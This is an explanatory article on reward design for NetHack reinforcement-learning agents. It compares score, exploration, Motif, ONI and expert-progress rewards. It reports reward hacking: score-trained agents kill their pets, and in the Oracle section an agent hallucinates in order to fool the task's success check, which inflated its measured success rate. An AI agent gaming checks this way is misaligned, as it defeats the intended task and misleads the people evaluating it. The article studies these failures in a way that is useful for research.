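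The size of the bonus matters more than the post suggests. Suppose an agent carrying the Amulet could explore a side branch before winning, with 600 unseen squares worth one point each and a 10% risk of dying. If the bonus for winning is 1,000 points, the detour gains 600 points and loses 100 on average, so the agent should explore first. If the bonus is 10 million, the average loss rises to 1 million, so the agent should skip the detour and win.

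We can work out how large a bonus is enough. Let $M$ be the most an agent can earn by exploring, $B$ the bonus, and $p^*$ the highest chance of winning that any policy has. A policy with that chance earns at least $Bp^*$ on average. An agent that wins with chance $p$ earns at most $M + Bp$. If the agent has the best policy for this reward, then $M + Bp \ge Bp^*$, which gives

$$p \ge p^* - \frac{M}{B}.$$

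With a maximum score of $M = 166{,}000$ and a winning bonus of $B = 10$ million, the agent gives up at most 1.7 percentage points of its chance of winning. If the score has no limit, no bonus is large enough to guarantee this.

If the software stops every game after a million steps, the score is finite too, so a big enough bonus would also work with a score reward. But that bonus would have to be larger for an agent that fights better and so scores faster, while the number of squares to explore stays the same. An agent that camps on the first floor also stops earning exploration reward once it has seen the whole floor, however long the game lasts.

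Discounting does much more damage. In *Learning About Progress From Experts*, Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023) trained NetHack agents with a discount factor of 0.997 and gave the length of a full game as more than 30,000 actions. Discounted over 30,000 actions, a bonus of 10 million is worth about $10^{-32}$ of the reward for one square. The bonus is worth less than one square to any agent more than about 5,400 steps from winning.

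So for most of the game, the agent would explore for the reward from nearby squares. This leads it down the stairs but doesn't teach it everything it needs. To enter Moloch's Sanctum, the character has to collect three special items and use them in a ritual. The agent gets no reward for picking up these items or the Amulet, although it can't see the last levels without them. When it dies, it also loses only the reward for squares it would have seen later, which an agent that discounts future rewards barely counts. It could end up rushing, like the score-trained agent in Klissarov and colleagues' experiment. When Bruce and colleagues trained agents on the Scout task combined with a reward of their own, the games lasted about 600 steps on average.

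### Motif, a reward from a language model's choices

Experienced NetHack players don't need points to know that finding a staircase is good. Klissarov and colleagues' method, Motif, tries to get this kind of judgement from a language model and turn it into a reward. The language model doesn't play the game and only compares the short messages that NetHack displays on 10% to 20% of screens, such as a report that a door has opened.

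First, the researchers collected messages from games played by agents at different stages of training. They gave 500,000 pairs of messages to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked it which of the two showed better play. It could also choose neither. They then trained a small neural network to give each message $a$ a number $r(a)$, so that the probability of preferring $a$ to $b$ was

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

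If one message has the number 2 and another has 0, the model should prefer the first about 88% of the time. The researchers then used these numbers as the reward to train a new agent with standard reinforcement learning. The messages with the highest rewards included ones about opening doors, finding hidden passages, going downstairs and killing monsters.

Two adjustments turned out to matter. Messages in the lower half of the ranking earn nothing, which removes some of the noise. And the reward for a message shrinks each time it appears in a game, to an eighth the second time and a twenty-seventh the third time. However often a message appears, its rewards add up to at most

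$$1 + \frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{27} + \dots \approx 1.2$$

times the first one. An agent that kills one newt after another soon gets almost nothing for it, although a new kind of monster produces a new message and a fresh reward.

When the researchers removed this reduction, the agent got stuck in endless loops. Llama 2 favoured messages about armour and weapons, which are useful to a player, but the agent kept pursuing these items even though it had no actions for using them.

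### How Motif compared with the score

Agents trained only on Motif's reward outscored the rushing agents trained on the score, and agents trained on both rewards scored higher still. The agents trained on both died sooner than those trained only on Motif's reward, but they had learned to fight before they descended and collected more gold on the way.

Agents also treated the character's pet differently under the two rewards. Those trained on the score killed it in 99.4% of games, since killing the pet earns points and stops it from killing monsters that the agent could have killed for points. Agents trained on Motif's reward alone killed it in 33.4% of games, though the rate varied a lot between training runs. Most human players would keep the pet because it helps them.

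The score still played a part in Motif's success. The messages came from agents trained on the score, and the usual prompt included an instruction for Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs. The method still worked without these hints in the prompt, but less well. The result suggests that the score is a poor reward for teaching an agent to score points, at least early in the game. A reward for opening a door comes well before the gold behind it, so the agent can more easily connect the reward with what it did.

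Changing the prompt also changes how the agent behaves. Klissarov and colleagues wrote prompts for agents that collect gold, go deeper or fight. Compared with an agent trained with a neutral prompt, the gold collector picked up 106% more gold and the fighter killed 150% more monsters, but the agent meant to go deeper made only 17% more descents. As a side effect, the fighting prompt raised the reward for attacking the pet.

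### Learning the reward during play

Motif needs a collection of messages before training starts, and its makers used the score to get one. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) removes this step. In its system, ONI, a language model labels messages from the agent's games while the agent learns. The language model is too slow to label everything, and over two billion steps it labelled about 810,000 messages, or 0.04% of what the agent saw.

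Zheng and colleagues tried three ways of using the labels. The simplest stores each message with its label, helpful or unhelpful, and looks up the label when the message appears again. The second trains a network to predict the label, so it can also judge new messages. The third compares pairs, as Motif does. The second matched Motif on the score and on reaching the third and fourth floors, but not on finding the Oracle. Simple lookup did nearly as well, probably because the same few messages keep appearing early in the game.

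The first two versions have the same problem as clipping. Finding a few gold pieces and finding hundreds both count as helpful, so they earn the same reward. This did little harm in these tests, and the more precise comparisons brought no clear gain. It could matter more later in the game, if finding a dagger earned the same reward as finding the Amulet.

The language model did help when the goal was more complicated. Zheng and colleagues also tested a reward that needs less computation and measures how similar a message's words are to a written goal. They gave one agent the goal of collecting gold without killing monsters, and another the reverse. The two goals use nearly the same words, and with this reward the agents behaved almost identically. With ONI, one concentrated on gold and the other on fighting.

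### Learning progress from expert players

Bruce and colleagues instead get their reward from recordings of people playing. They trained a network on 16,478 recordings by the ten players with the highest Z-scores, which depend on wins, to guess how many steps apart two screens from the same game were. If the later screen shows more of the map or a stronger character, the network should guess that many steps of expert play separate the two. The recordings don't have to include the players' key presses.

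During training, a network predicts how many steps of expert play separate the current screen from the one eight steps earlier. The agent receives 0.01 times that number, in addition to the ordinary reward for its task. If the eight steps look like forty steps of expert play, it gets 0.4. Moving backward should give a negative distance, which discourages going back and forth, but the rewards for the two directions may not cancel exactly, whereas in potential-based shaping they would.

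This worked well on tasks with sparse rewards. Agents using it earned rewards on four tasks, including finding the Oracle, while the other methods Bruce and colleagues tested earned none on those tasks. On the Score and Scout tasks, where rewards are frequent, it did about as well as the other methods.

The first problem was the turn counter that NetHack can show on screen. A network given this number can calculate the time between two screens without learning anything about progress. Even aimless actions then earn a reward, because they usually make time pass. Agents trained this way explored poorly, so the researchers hid the counter.

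The other numbers on the screen are harder to hide, because they do carry information about progress. The trained network used the character's floor, experience level, armour and gold, as well as the game score, so the score still influenced this reward even though the players had been chosen for their wins.

The agents were also more reckless than people usually are, and produced signs of progress faster than the experts had. An expert who reaches a new floor has normally prepared for it, but the agent gets its reward for arriving even if it is unprepared. Bruce and colleagues also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks where success means keeping things as they are, such as balancing a pole. Some of NetHack is like that, such as when a wounded character needs to rest.

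### The agent that hallucinated the Oracle

Rewarding the agent for reaching a landmark seems safer than any of these, because the game ends once the agent gets the reward, so it can't collect the reward repeatedly. The Oracle is a reasonable choice, because getting there takes some skill at fighting and exploring. Bruce and colleagues found that a player of intermediate ability reached it in 48.2% of 170 games.

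The reward alone is too sparse for an agent to learn from, so Klissarov and colleagues combined it with Motif's reward. The agent succeeded in about 30% of games. Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40% in their account of the work, but the original figure is safer to use. When the researchers watched the agent play, they saw that it almost never left the first floor.

The agent first stayed alive for thousands of steps, until it met a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which makes a character hallucinate. A hallucinating character sees every monster as something else, and what it sees keeps changing. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without attacking, even if it attacked the agent. If the agent survived long enough, the monster eventually looked like the Oracle. The NLE checked only how nearby characters appeared on the screen, so it counted the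 task as complete.

Neither reward explains this behavior by itself. An agent trained only to find the Oracle didn't discover the trick, because it never learned to survive that long. Motif's reward alone generally led to sensible play. When the two were combined, Motif's reward taught the agent to fight and stay alive, and the Oracle reward encouraged it to hallucinate. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". A better-trained agent can find exploits in parts of the game that a worse one never reaches.

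The trick disappeared when the researchers reworded the prompt for Llama 2. The new prompt asked for much the same judgement but called the texts messages instead of descriptions and asked the model to comment on uncertainty. The resulting agent went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. On the score task, the two prompts gave similar results. The exploit was still available, and nobody could have predicted the difference from reading the two prompts, so the second shouldn't be considered safe.

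Correcting the success check is a more reliable fix. A modified task required the agent to stand beside the Oracle while not hallucinating. Motif's agent still succeeded in some games, but less often than before. It could learn the intended task to some extent, but the original 30% success rate overstated how well.

Zheng and colleagues later kept the faulty version of the task in their tests, but noted that agents could exploit it. A higher success rate there doesn't show that an agent is better at descending, so ONI's lower result may be only weak evidence that it is worse. Bruce and colleagues' agents had the same opportunity, but their games on the Oracle task lasted only 547 steps on average, which left little time to wait for a yellow mold, so most of their successes were probably real.

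### Which faults each reward removes

| Reward | Fault of the score it reduces | Fault it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped points | Unstable learning from very large gains | Large and small achievements count the same |
| New squares and a bonus for winning | Endless points on one floor, and nothing for ascending | No credit for essential items, and little reason to be careful |
| Motif and ONI | Repeated kills of the same monster, and early rushing | Behaviour depends on a prompt in ways that are hard to predict |
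| Progress learned from experts | Too few rewards on the way to a distant goal | The agent can copy the signs of good play without the preparation |
| Finding the Oracle | Any gain from repetition | Almost nothing to learn from at first, and a single check to fool |

Rewards that run out are the best remedy for camping. Examples include rewarding each square only once and shrinking the reward for a repeated message, and neither requires a new theory of good play. Rushing needs a different remedy, because an agent that races downstairs also finds new squares and messages. Motif's agents did survive longer, but the evidence comes from early floors, where killing monsters and becoming stronger are nearly always sensible.

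Only the exploration proposal includes a reward for ascending, and no agent in these experiments got far enough to earn it. Adding such a bonus to Motif or to the experts' reward would be easy, but the Oracle experiment is a reason to test the combined reward, even if each part has worked well alone.
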